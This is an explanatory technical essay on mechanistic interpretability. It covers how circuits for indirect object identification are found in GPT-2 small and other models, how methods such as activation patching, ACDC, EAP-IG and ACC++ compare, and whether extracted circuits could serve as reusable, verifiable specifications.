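# Extracting Shared Circuits and Algorithms from a Language Model as a Basis for Reusable Specifications

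## What circuits and specifications are, and why one might come from the other

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its answers are easy to observe, but how it arrives at them is harder to explain, because training, rather than a programmer, set the millions or billions of numbers that determine them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field of mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Much of this work is a search for circuits, small parts of a network that account for most of what it does on some task.

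Suppose a model uses the same circuit for every query (an input text) of a certain kind, and someone can write down the algorithm that the circuit carries out. This algorithm might then serve as a specification, a precise statement that people check once and rely on for every query of that kind.

A small task called indirect object identification (IOI) shows what this would involve. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a competent reader continues with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that is tiny by current standards, performs this task.

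### How a transformer answers a query

GPT-2 small is a transformer, as are nearly all current language models. It receives the query as a row of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in terms of the residual stream, a running vector at each position. The model's layers read from this vector and add their results back into it. Whatever a layer adds stays there for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

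Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks read from the stream and write to it. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at the final "to" compares the vector there with the vectors at all earlier tokens, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of what it read to the stream at "to". Which positions a head reads from and what it copies from them depend on separate sets of learned weights, so researchers can study the two separately. An MLP block takes the vector at a single position, expands it, applies a nonlinear function and adds the result back to the stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) associates attention heads with routing information, and MLP blocks with transforming it and recalling facts.

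After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix that yields one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If "Mary" scores 3.56 higher than "John", the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability.

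GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP block. Writing e for the initial vector at the final position, and a and m for what each layer's heads and MLP block add there, the final vector is

e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₂ + m₁₂).

Each a is a sum over 12 heads. Apart from constant offsets, the vector that determines the choice between Mary and John is therefore a sum of 157 terms: the initial vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. The logits depend almost linearly on this sum (layer normalisation rescales it first), so we can estimate how much each term pushes the model towards "Mary". This additivity is the main reason transformers are suited to being analysed component by component.

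### The model as a graph, and a circuit in it

The 157 shares count only direct effects. A head in an early layer may contribute nothing directly to the final vector and still be essential because a later head uses its output. To track these dependencies, researchers draw the model as a computational graph whose nodes are components. An edge runs from one node to another if the output of the first reaches the second. Since all components at a position share one residual stream, almost every earlier component has an edge to almost every later one, which makes the full graph too dense to read.

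A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on a query or a task. Its nodes can be whole components or features, which are patterns in the internal vectors that correspond to a recognisable concept. The choice between coarse and fine nodes changes what a circuit can explain.

A subgraph needs a rule for how to run it. Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside the circuit, which means they removed its contribution, by replacing its output with its average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. The average preserves the grammar of the sentence but erases the information about who gave and who received. With 26 heads left working normally, the model's preference for "Mary" kept 87% of its original strength. That percentage is a measure of faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model.

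The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. The paper gives the figure as 1.1% because it counts each pair of a head and a token position separately. The team also left all the MLP blocks running. Removing any single block after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of those together made the model unable to do the task. The IOI circuit is therefore an account of the attention heads, and much of the rest of the model was still running and remains unexplained.

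It also describes a task, meaning a set of queries that call for the same kind of answer. The 87% is an average over many sentences, so the model may handle some of them by another route. Barez and colleagues distinguish this work from research that traces a circuit for a single query, usually with features as nodes. Per-query circuits are more informative for reuse, because the only way to find out whether circuits are shared is to compare them across queries. Most methods in both lines of research explain the choice of a single token. Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many generated tokens as still hard to analyse, and much of what people now use language models for involves such behaviour.

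### What a specification states

A specification consists of an input condition (a precondition, in programming terms), which picks out a set of inputs, and an output condition (a postcondition), which must hold for every input in that set. A first attempt at a specification for IOI might have as its input condition that the sentence is built from one of Wang and colleagues' 15 templates with two different names, a place and an object. The output condition would be that the logit of the indirect object exceeds that of the subject.

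GPT-2 small satisfied this on 99.3% of 100,000 generated sentences, an impressive test score, but the roughly 700 counterexamples make the claim false as a specification. One would have to narrow the input condition to exclude them, or settle for a claim about rates.

Small changes in the output condition matter too. The model nearly always gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but the average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because the rest is spread over other continuations. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later audit of the same model on the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. This does not contradict the 99.3%, because the two studies used different queries and scoring, but "GPT-2 small can do IOI" is too loose a claim to check.

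The attempt above is a behavioural specification because it describes only the model's output. It requires the indirect object's name to score higher than the subject's on every query in the set. A structural specification describes which components act. For example, it could require that the 26 heads be enough to produce that ranking on every query in the set when the outputs of all other heads are replaced with averages. An algorithmic specification describes the steps the model follows, which here are to identify the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

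Wang and colleagues connect the last two by assigning a group of heads to each part of the procedure. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first and record that the name has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this information to the final position, where it reduces the name-mover heads' attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output.

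The steps a model follows matter even to users who care only about its behaviour, because many different procedures can produce the same answers on the queries someone happened to test. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, give the example of GPT-3 on stories about false beliefs, a standard test of whether children grasp what other people think. One researcher found that it performed as well as nine-year-olds. Another made minor changes to the stories that left the required inference intact, and performance dropped sharply. The original scores were accurate for the stories tested but gave little guidance about how the model would do on others. Knowledge of the mechanism might have been a better guide, and Barez and colleagues list guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs among the purposes for which mechanistic analysis is most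 needed.

IOI is a modest example of how knowing a model's algorithm can help find exceptions to a claim about its behaviour. The algorithm discards repeated names, so it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the two people are introduced and before John hands something over. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The team concedes that people would have found such sentences without the circuit, given enough effort.

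The same result is also evidence that the three-step algorithm doesn't fully describe the model. Followed literally, the algorithm would discard both names and have nothing left to output, but the model still preferred "Mary" in about 77% of these cases.

### Two ways to a guarantee

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) explicitly aim to get more than explanations out of circuits. They want powerful AI to run only as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. Producing such code involves discovering the algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, generating the code, and proving that the code complies. They note that machine learning already outdoes people at the discovery step in areas such as translation, but leaves the result in a form that nobody can read.

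Tegmark and Omohundro's remedy is to use neural networks to learn algorithms and conventional software to run them. Networks learn well because training can improve them by small continuous adjustments, whereas a search through possible programs has to jump between discrete candidates in an exponentially large space. Once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, this advantage no longer matters, and conventional software could run the algorithm just as efficiently. They see two routes from network to software. An AI system can write the verified code itself, much as a physicist writes down a law. Or another AI, with access to every weight of the trained network, can use mechanistic interpretability to extract what the network has learned. They worry that a system able to put all its own knowledge into code may have to be as capable as a human in every area, in which case the first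 route might become available too late.

In both cases, people would not need to follow the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A complete checker for one widely used proof language takes about 300 lines of Python.

The weak point is the assumption that what a network has learned can be written as compact code. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the insides of language models as too messy for easy verification, which is a motive for extraction and also a reason to doubt that it will succeed. The progress reported since then is mostly on the other route, in which AI systems write code from a human's specification. In the later talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny for systems that had to produce both a program and a proof from a formal specification. These rates do not measure how much anyone can recover from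 a trained network.

In this scheme, people write the specification and the extracted algorithm has to satisfy it. The extracted algorithm only describes what the model does, so using it as the specification would also require deciding whether the model should behave that way.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a framework that doesn't require extraction. It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which certifies that the system, or a particular output of it, meets the specification according to the world model. The framework includes a world model because most safety requirements concern outcomes. The verifier needs one to check a requirement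 such as "this advice harms nobody", though not one such as "Mary scores above John", which only relates an input to an output.

The guarantee holds even if nobody understands how the AI system works. In one of the paper's examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, and the verifier checks that the two programs behave the same way.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the interpretability route as an alternative for cases where no adequate world model is available. They doubt it because a skilled policy tends to be more complicated than the world it operates in. Describing how to play chess well, for example, takes more than the single page needed for the rules. They consider it an empirical question which of the two is easier to write down in a given domain. For IOI, the extracted rule is short. It is much less clear whether short rules are typical of what language models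 do or whether researchers picked this task because its rule is short.

### What reuse depends on

An extracted specification can stand in for fresh analysis of each new query only if five claims hold together.

1. The same parts recur. The heads that pick out Mary in one sentence must be the ones that pick out the right name in others of its kind.
2. Researchers can find those parts reliably. A different sample of sentences, or a different substitute for the ablated outputs, should not lead to a different circuit.
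3. The parts carry out one algorithm that someone can describe. A fixed set of heads might fit several descriptions equally well, or run several procedures side by side.
4. Someone can check the description against the model. Agreement on sampled sentences is evidence, but a specification speaks of every input in its set, and establishing that takes a proof.
5. The description covers the next query. A single extra mention of Mary was enough to raise GPT-2 small's error rate from under 1% to 23%, so there has to be a way of telling, before relying on the specification, whether a new sentence meets its input condition.

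## Tracing the circuit behind a single query

Saying that a circuit produced an answer is a causal claim, so researchers test it by interfering with the model while it answers and checking whether the answer changes. Observing the components isn't enough, because an attention head may carry information that no later part of the model uses.

### Activation patching

The usual way to interfere with a component is activation patching, which replaces its output with the output it gave on another query. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as three runs of the model, which go as follows for IOI.

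1. Clean run: the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" and prefers "Mary". The researcher saves the output of every component.
2. Corrupted run: the model reads the same sentence with Mary as the giver, and prefers "John". The researcher saves these outputs too.
3. Patched run: the model reads one of the two sentences again, but at one component the researcher substitutes the output saved from the other. Everything after that component is computed as usual from the altered value.

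The substitution can go in either direction, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions are not symmetric. Denoising puts a clean output into the corrupted run, which restores part of the signal and tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the answer back. Noising puts a corrupted output into the clean run, which removes part of the signal and tests whether the model needs that component to keep its answer.

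The two can disagree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, so there are 6 points to restore or lose.

| Component patched (invented) | Signal restored: new difference | Share restored | Signal removed: new difference | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +1.8 | 80% | −1.2 | 70% |
| Head B | +1.2 | 70% | +2.4 | 10% |
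| Head C | −2.7 | 5% | +0.6 | 40% |
| Head D | −3.0 | 0% | +3.0 | 0% |

Head A matters in both tests and head D in neither. Restoring head B can bring back the answer, but removing it has little effect, as would happen if another head did the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, where either input is enough. Head C is more like one input of an AND gate. Restoring it alone achieves little because its partner is still corrupted, but removing it clearly hurts performance. A researcher who patched in only one direction would have overlooked either B or C.

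The clean output of a late head already reflects what earlier heads contributed to it, so restoring that output alone may recover the whole answer while the heads it relied on appear to do nothing. Denoising therefore tends to find a cross-section of the circuit, and noising is needed to find the rest.

The choice of corrupted sentence determines which components the test can detect. Both sentences above contain two names, one of them repeated. A component that only detects that a name is repeated therefore gives the same output on both, and patching it changes nothing. To find that component, the researcher needs a corrupted sentence with three different names. A circuit traced this way explains only the difference between two queries, not everything the model did on one of them.

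Scoring can also mislead. In the invented example, a patch that damaged the output so that "Mary" and "John" became equally likely would move the logit difference from −3 to 0 and count as 50% restored. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference more than other measures, because components add to it almost linearly, but they advise checking the two logits separately.

### The circuit that people found by hand

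Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit using path patching, a narrower version of this technique that changes what one component passes to one chosen later component and leaves its other effects unchanged. They started at the logits and worked backwards, looking first for the heads that directly influenced the choice of name, then for the heads that influenced those.

Three heads in the later layers, called name movers, raised the preference for "Mary" most strongly. They attended from the final "to" to the correct name with an average weight of 0.59. To check that they copy whatever name they attend to, the team passed vectors for individual names through each head's output weights. The name's logit was among the five highest in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The team continued backwards from the name movers and looked for heads with overlapping functions,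 which gave the full set of 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | At the "and" after the first "John", record which name came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to the "and" that followed the first, using the record left there |
| S-inhibition heads | At "to", read from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
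| Name movers | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | At "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if researchers ablate the name movers |

The four S-inhibition heads pass on two pieces of information, the name to avoid and the position to avoid, and the position has the larger effect. The team replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with different position information. This did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the damage was under 8%. "Discard the name that occurs twice" is therefore a slightly idealised description, because GPT-2 small mostly avoids reading from the position where the repeated name first appeared.

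When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads made up for the loss. The negative name movers work against the right answer. The team speculates that these heads help the model hedge, which would limit the penalty for confident mistakes in training. Both the backup heads and the negative name movers make circuits harder to find for every automatic method.

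### Automating the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a method that automates the patching. ACDC starts with the full computational graph and, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes, moves backwards from the output. At each edge it substitutes the corrupted value and measures how far the output distribution shifts, usually by KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. If the shift is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge; otherwise it keeps it.

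The order in which ACDC tests edges matters because deletions accumulate. If two edges do the same job, ACDC can delete the first with little effect, but the second then becomes indispensable and stays. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two edges and gives no sign that the other existed.

The method is also slow. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports that direct patching takes two forward passes to score each edge, and that GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, has 386,713. Tracing one query therefore takes about 65,000 passes in the first model and over 770,000 in the second.

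Edge attribution patching (EAP), from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates all of these effects at once. It treats the model as if it were linear around the clean run. For an edge that carries the value e in the clean run and e′ in the corrupted run, the estimated effect of corrupting it is

score(e) = (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e,

where L is the measure of performance, such as the logit difference. The first factor says how much the value would change and the second how sensitive the output is to that change. EAP ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top k. As Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note, attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total, however many edges there are.

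A gradient describes a function only near the point where it is measured. KL divergence is the extreme case. It is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient at the clean run is zero for every edge, and EAP has to use a different measure. Milder versions of the problem occur wherever an effect levels off. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that an edge carries 0 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean run, and that the logit difference rises by 1.2 for each unit up to 2.5 and then stays flat. Corrupting the edge would lower the logit difference by 3, but EAP gives the edge a score of 0 because the curve is flat at the clean value.

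EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a path between the two runs. With z and z′ for the clean and corrupted token embeddings, the vectors with which the model starts, it computes

score(e) = (e′ − e) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂e, with the k-th gradient taken at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k = 1, …, m.

In the invented example, if the edge's value rises evenly along the path and m is 4, the gradients are 1.2, 1.2, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.6, by the distance of 4 gives an effect of size 2.4, much closer to the true 3. This method requires m gradient computations, while EAP requires one. Wu and Barez set m to 20. Neither formula accounts for redundancy, because both score each edge as though it acted alone.

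Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues proposed in 2024, selects edges jointly. It gives every edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the clean value gets through, with the corrupted value making up the rest. Gradient descent adjusts the masks, leaving the model's weights fixed, to bring as many masks as possible to zero while keeping the output close to the full model's. Because all the masks change together, the search can account for edges that matter only in combination. However, each circuit needs its own training run, which is a lot of computation for explaining a single query.

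### How the methods rank

Early comparisons measured how much of a hand-found circuit each method recovered, and ACDC recovered most of the known circuits. *IBCircuit* (2026) still uses this test and reports that its method does better than ACDC on IOI but worse on Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. The test treats the hand-found circuit as the right answer, but nobody has shown that these circuits are complete or unique.

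The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), scores circuits by what they do. It has a public test set for development and a private one for its leaderboard. For a circuit C it computes

faithfulness(C) = (L(C) − L(corrupted)) / (L(model) − L(corrupted)),

which is 1 if the circuit performs exactly as well as the model and 0 if it does no better than the model on corrupted queries. Each method submits circuits of many sizes, and two numbers summarise the resulting curve. CPR is the area under it, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

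CPR and CMD can rank circuits differently. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may produce a stronger preference for "Mary" than GPT-2 small does, which puts its faithfulness above 1. CPR rewards this overshoot, while CMD penalises it. CMD is the better guide for a specification, because a specification has to describe the model as it is rather than an improved version of it.

According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a variant of EAP-IG had the best average in the original benchmark results. Later work has improved on it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective entries in a competition on the benchmark combined several methods or filtered out components whose contribution was unstable. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), kept EAP-style scores but resampled the data to find edges that consistently helped, and replaced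 greedy selection with integer programming. This improved results on almost all the models and tasks it tested. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that on Llama 3.1 its method, RelP, had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on two others. It took the other methods' scores from the original benchmark paper, so this doesn't show how RelP compares with the competition entries. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) claims only to match EAP and EAP-IG.

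The most recent results are in *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026). Its method, JuntaLearner, is meant to handle interactions between components, such as the backup behaviour in IOI. The paper compares JuntaLearner with circuits released for another method, MAttr, on twelve model-task pairs from the public test set. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. JuntaLearner does much better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging about 0.24 against 0.92 for MAttr. Each paper chooses its own baselines, so there is no single current ranking, but the gains have fairly consistently come from dropping unstable edges and no longer treating components as independent.

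### When there is only one query

All of these scores are averages over a dataset. Wu and Barez found that EAP-IG does considerably worse when it has to explain a single query. With 1,000 edges of GPT-2 small, a circuit for IOI as a whole recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the dataset, while circuits traced for individual IOI queries recovered less than 50% on average. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a quarter of the model, before it did better than picking edges at random.

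They give two reasons. First, gradients on a single input are noisy, so some irrelevant edges get high scores by chance. Averaging over a dataset would reduce this noise. Second, the scores don't measure the combined effects of edges.

The faithfulness formula breaks down too. On one marketing question, the difference between the probability of the right option and the average of the wrong ones was −0.04 for the model, −0.16 for the model on the corrupted question, and 0.10 for the circuit. The circuit behaves quite differently from the model, but dividing by the small gap of 0.12 yields a faithfulness of about 2.15, which could pass for a great success. Wu and Barez replace the formula with normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

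NDF = 1 − min(|L(model) − L(circuit)| / |L(model) − L(corrupted)|, 1).

It equals 1 when the circuit matches the model exactly, and falls equally for deviations in either direction. The marketing circuit gets 0, the value reached once the deviation is as large as the gap between the model's scores on the original and corrupted queries.

When EAP-IG failed to find a faithful circuit from a query, it often found one from a paraphrase, and that circuit worked on the original query. The Best-of-N search method therefore generates nine paraphrases, builds a circuit from each and from the query itself, runs all ten circuits on the original query, and keeps the one with the highest NDF. On MMLU questions, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model, reached an average NDF of 0.6. Plain EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same score.

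An average of 0.6 leaves much unexplained. In the paper's opening example, a medical question, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.81 and the circuit gives it 0.56. Picking the best of ten circuits by a single number on a single query is also risky, because a circuit might hit the right number by chance.

Wu and Barez offer two pieces of evidence that the circuits did not match the model's output by luck. First, the ten circuits for one randomly chosen IOI query and the circuit for the whole task each had 500 edges, and 66 edges appeared in all of them. This overlap is suggestive, but it comes from one query. Second, they took 32 sentences on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias and switched off gender-related features found in the best circuit for each sentence and, separately, in the worst. Switching off features from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits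 on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst. The reduction per feature was also larger, so the difference was not only due to the best circuits containing more of these features. A circuit that matched the output by coincidence would be unlikely to guide an intervention this well.

The paraphrases are perhaps the most interesting part for reuse, because on IOI they were nine other queries from the dataset rather than rewordings. A circuit traced on one query could account for the answer to another, which is a small piece of evidence that the circuits for different queries share parts.

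### Tracing attention without a corrupted query

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) instead use ACC++ to investigate why a head attended where it did. The method works from a single forward pass and needs no corrupted query.

How strongly a head at position d attends to position s depends on the score x_dᵀ Ω x_s, where x_d and x_s are the vectors in the residual stream and Ω is the head's query-key matrix, a product of two of its weight matrices. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple pieces, splits the score into a sum over channels:

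x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s).

A channel contributes strongly when the vector at d points along uₖ and the vector at s points along vₖ. Each of those vectors is itself a sum of what earlier components wrote, so every pairing of an earlier component with a channel is a candidate signal. The method then selects the signals that matter:

1. It scores each candidate by integrated gradients, the same averaging that EAP-IG uses, applied here to the attention weight. Attention weights sum to 1 over all the tokens, so the scoring has to allow for a signal that works by drawing attention away from a competitor.
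2. It removes candidates one at a time, the highest-scoring first, and recomputes the attention weight after each removal.
3. It stops when the weight falls below 2.5/d, where d is the number of tokens the head could attend to. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.

The example sentence has 14 tokens, so a head at the final "to" that spread its attention evenly would give each about 7%. The threshold is 2.5 times that, or about 18%. For a name mover that puts 59% of its attention on "Mary", ACC++ removes signals until that share falls below the threshold. Franco and colleagues chose the factor of 2.5 because, in all three models they studied, the distribution of attention weights bends near that value, separating ordinary attention from unusually concentrated attention. They leave a more principled choice to future work.

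To trace a whole circuit, ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. It finds the signals that explain the attention of each head among them, moves to the components that wrote those signals, and repeats this until it reaches the start of the model. The signals are often very simple. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 66% of them used a single channel. Altering these signals changed the model's answers substantially, while altering random signals had much weaker effects, so the signals ACC++ finds affect the output as well as the attention weights. Because the method takes little compute, it is practical to trace thousands of queries separately, and the circuits traced this way for IOI could be grouped into families.

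ACC++ explains where attention heads attend. MLP blocks appear in its graphs as sources of signals, but ACC++ does not explain how they compute their outputs.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) analyses the computation inside MLP blocks using transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. These features correspond to one recognisable concept more often than the block's original neurons do, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic uses a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads at one layer and can write to all later ones.

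For a given query, the researchers replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder and fix the attention patterns at their values from the original model's run on that query. This makes the influence of one feature on another linear, so they can compute the strength of every edge by multiplication. After pruning, the result is an attribution graph that runs from the tokens through features to the answer, with extra nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain them, while ACC++ has the opposite limitation.

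The main reservation is that the graph describes a replacement network rather than the model itself. Wu and Barez point out that such replacements often fail to reconstruct the model's internal values, may not reflect how the model really computes, and take a lot of compute to train. They concede that features give a finer picture than heads and blocks do, and regard the two approaches as complementary. The reservation is more serious for a specification than for an explanation, because results about the replacement apply to the model only as far as someone can bound the difference between them.

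Work in 2026 has partly moved away from using the replacement model. Wu and Barez find the circuit in the model itself, then optionally add features. Franco and colleagues used ACC++ on Gemma-2 2B to trace Anthropic's well-known query asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP, which did well on the benchmark for Llama 3.1, uses the model's own neurons as nodes.

### Testing whether a circuit is right

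Wang and colleagues set three tests for a circuit, and their results show why one is not enough. The first test, faithfulness, checks whether the circuit is sufficient to reproduce the model's behavior. The 26-head circuit fell short of the model's logit difference by 0.46. A cruder circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was off by only 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness despite being less complete.

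Completeness is meant to catch this. If the circuit C contains everything that the model M uses, then removing any set of heads K from both should affect both alike, so that

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every K, where F is the average logit difference. Removing the name movers from the crude circuit cripples it, while the full model carries on with its backups. There are about 67 million possible sets K for 26 heads, so the team could only sample. Sets chosen at random, and whole groups of heads, revealed no serious gap in the 26-head circuit. A search designed to find bad cases did, with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original effect. The best-known circuit in the field thus fails the strictest version of its authors' own test.

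The third test, minimality, checks whether every head in the circuit is needed. A head passes if, after some set of other heads is removed, removing that head as well changes the logit difference. All 26 heads passed, though for some the change was as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

None of this shows that a circuit is the only one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers often patch a set of components, see the behaviour change on average, and then call the set "the mechanism". Other sets might have the same effect. The paper also treats necessity as a claim about a particular input, namely that the model would have answered this query differently without these components. An average over a dataset can't establish that claim, but a per-query circuit implies it, so someone who traces one should remove the circuit's parts on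 that query as well as running them alone.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections stay active during the test. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the discovery method rejected. They tested ACDC circuits for a simple copying task in five Pythia models and found that this practice raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

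Shi and colleagues (2024) turned such criteria into formal hypothesis tests. They tested whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether removing the circuit eliminates that behaviour, and whether any edge is superfluous, using randomly drawn circuits as a baseline. They examined six published circuits. The ones that researchers had deliberately built into a model met the ideal criteria, but those discovered in trained models, including IOI, met them only to varying degrees.

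## Which parts recur across similar queries and related tasks

Tracing a thousand queries separately produces a thousand circuits, which will differ at least a little. A specification for all of those queries must be based on what the circuits have in common. Several methods can identify the common parts, and their results can differ.

### Combining many circuits

Most discovery methods score each edge on every query, average the scores, and keep the edges with the highest averages. Averaging cancels chance errors, but it can also cancel real differences between queries. A head that pushes towards the right answer on half the queries and against it on the other half may have an average score close to zero.

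To build a consensus circuit, the researcher instead selects a circuit for each query and keeps every part that appears in at least a stated share of those circuits. A part counts once for each circuit it appears in, however high it scored, so a few extreme queries can't dominate the result.

Clustering compares the queries' circuits in pairs, without assuming that the queries share a circuit. The comparison often uses the Jaccard index, the number of parts two circuits have in common divided by the number of parts that occur in either. Two circuits with a high index go into the same group, and the queries behind each group form a query family.

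Suppose ten queries each have a circuit of three heads. Six use heads A, B and C, and the other four use A, D and E.

| Way of combining the ten circuits | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest three averages, if all heads score alike when active | A, B, C |
| Highest three averages, if D and E score three times as high as the others | A, D, E |
| Consensus at 50% | A, B, C |
| Consensus at 100% | A |
| Clustering | Two families, with a Jaccard index of 1/5 between their circuits |

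Only clustering shows that the model has two routes to the answer. The averages and the 50% consensus describe one route and drop the other. The strictest consensus keeps only the head that all ten queries use, and that head probably can't produce any of the answers alone. But a clustering algorithm will sort any collection of circuits into groups, even if there are no real groups, so someone still has to check how much closer the circuits in a group are to each other than to circuits outside it.

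### Comparing queries of different length

All of these methods need a way to decide when two queries use "the same" part. This is easy with whole components, because head 9 of layer 5 is the same head in every query. It is harder when position matters. In the IOI circuit, duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and name movers act at the final "to" in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". In a longer sentence with the same pattern, the corresponding words are at different positions. Averaging the scores for the tenth token across both sentences would mix a name in one with a preposition in the other.

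The simplest way to compare components across queries of different lengths is to ignore position and add up each component's scores over all the tokens. This doesn't distinguish a head acting at the repeated name from the same head acting at the end. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) keeps the distinction with a schema that divides each query into consecutive spans and labels each span by its role. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", for example, "war" could be labeled Subject. "Black Plague" in another query would get the same label and count as a single position, although it is two words long. The spans come in a fixed order and cover the whole query, so a method can average the scores for an edge between two roles even when the queries differ in length.

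People choose these labels according to meaning, grammar or other patterns in the data, sometimes guided by what they already know about the model. The choice determines which tokens are averaged together. In IOI, one could label the names by role (indirect object, subject) or by order (first name, second name). Order labels match John in "When John and Mary went to the store" with Mary in "When Mary and John went to the store", while role labels match John with John if he has the same role in both. If the model's computation depends on order but the researcher labels by role, the averages will mix tokens that the model processes differently, making the circuit harder to identify.

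A schema is also a first draft of a specification's input condition, because the comparison excludes queries that don't fit the schema, and anything built on the comparison doesn't cover them either.

### Families of circuits within one task

Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to test whether IOI has one circuit or several. They wrote 15 wordings of the task. Most are close to the familiar sentence in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, but a few differ more. In two of them, for example, the pair have a long argument and then one says something to the other. Each wording came in two name orders. In BABA sentences the subject is named first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to"), and in ABBA sentences the indirect object is named first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the drink to"). They used 100 queries for each combination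 of wording and name order, for a total of 3,000.

The three models were GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M, which is similar in size and design, and Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google. The team traced a circuit for every query that the model answered correctly, so the results describe only how these models succeed at the task.

To compare circuits, the team turned each one into a set and clustered the sets by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index. They tried three kinds of set:

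- nodes (heads and MLP blocks), of which GPT-2 small has 156;
- edges between components, with 10,296 possibilities;
- edges together with the channel of the receiving head that carries the signal. Each head has 64 channels, which gives 658,944 possibilities.

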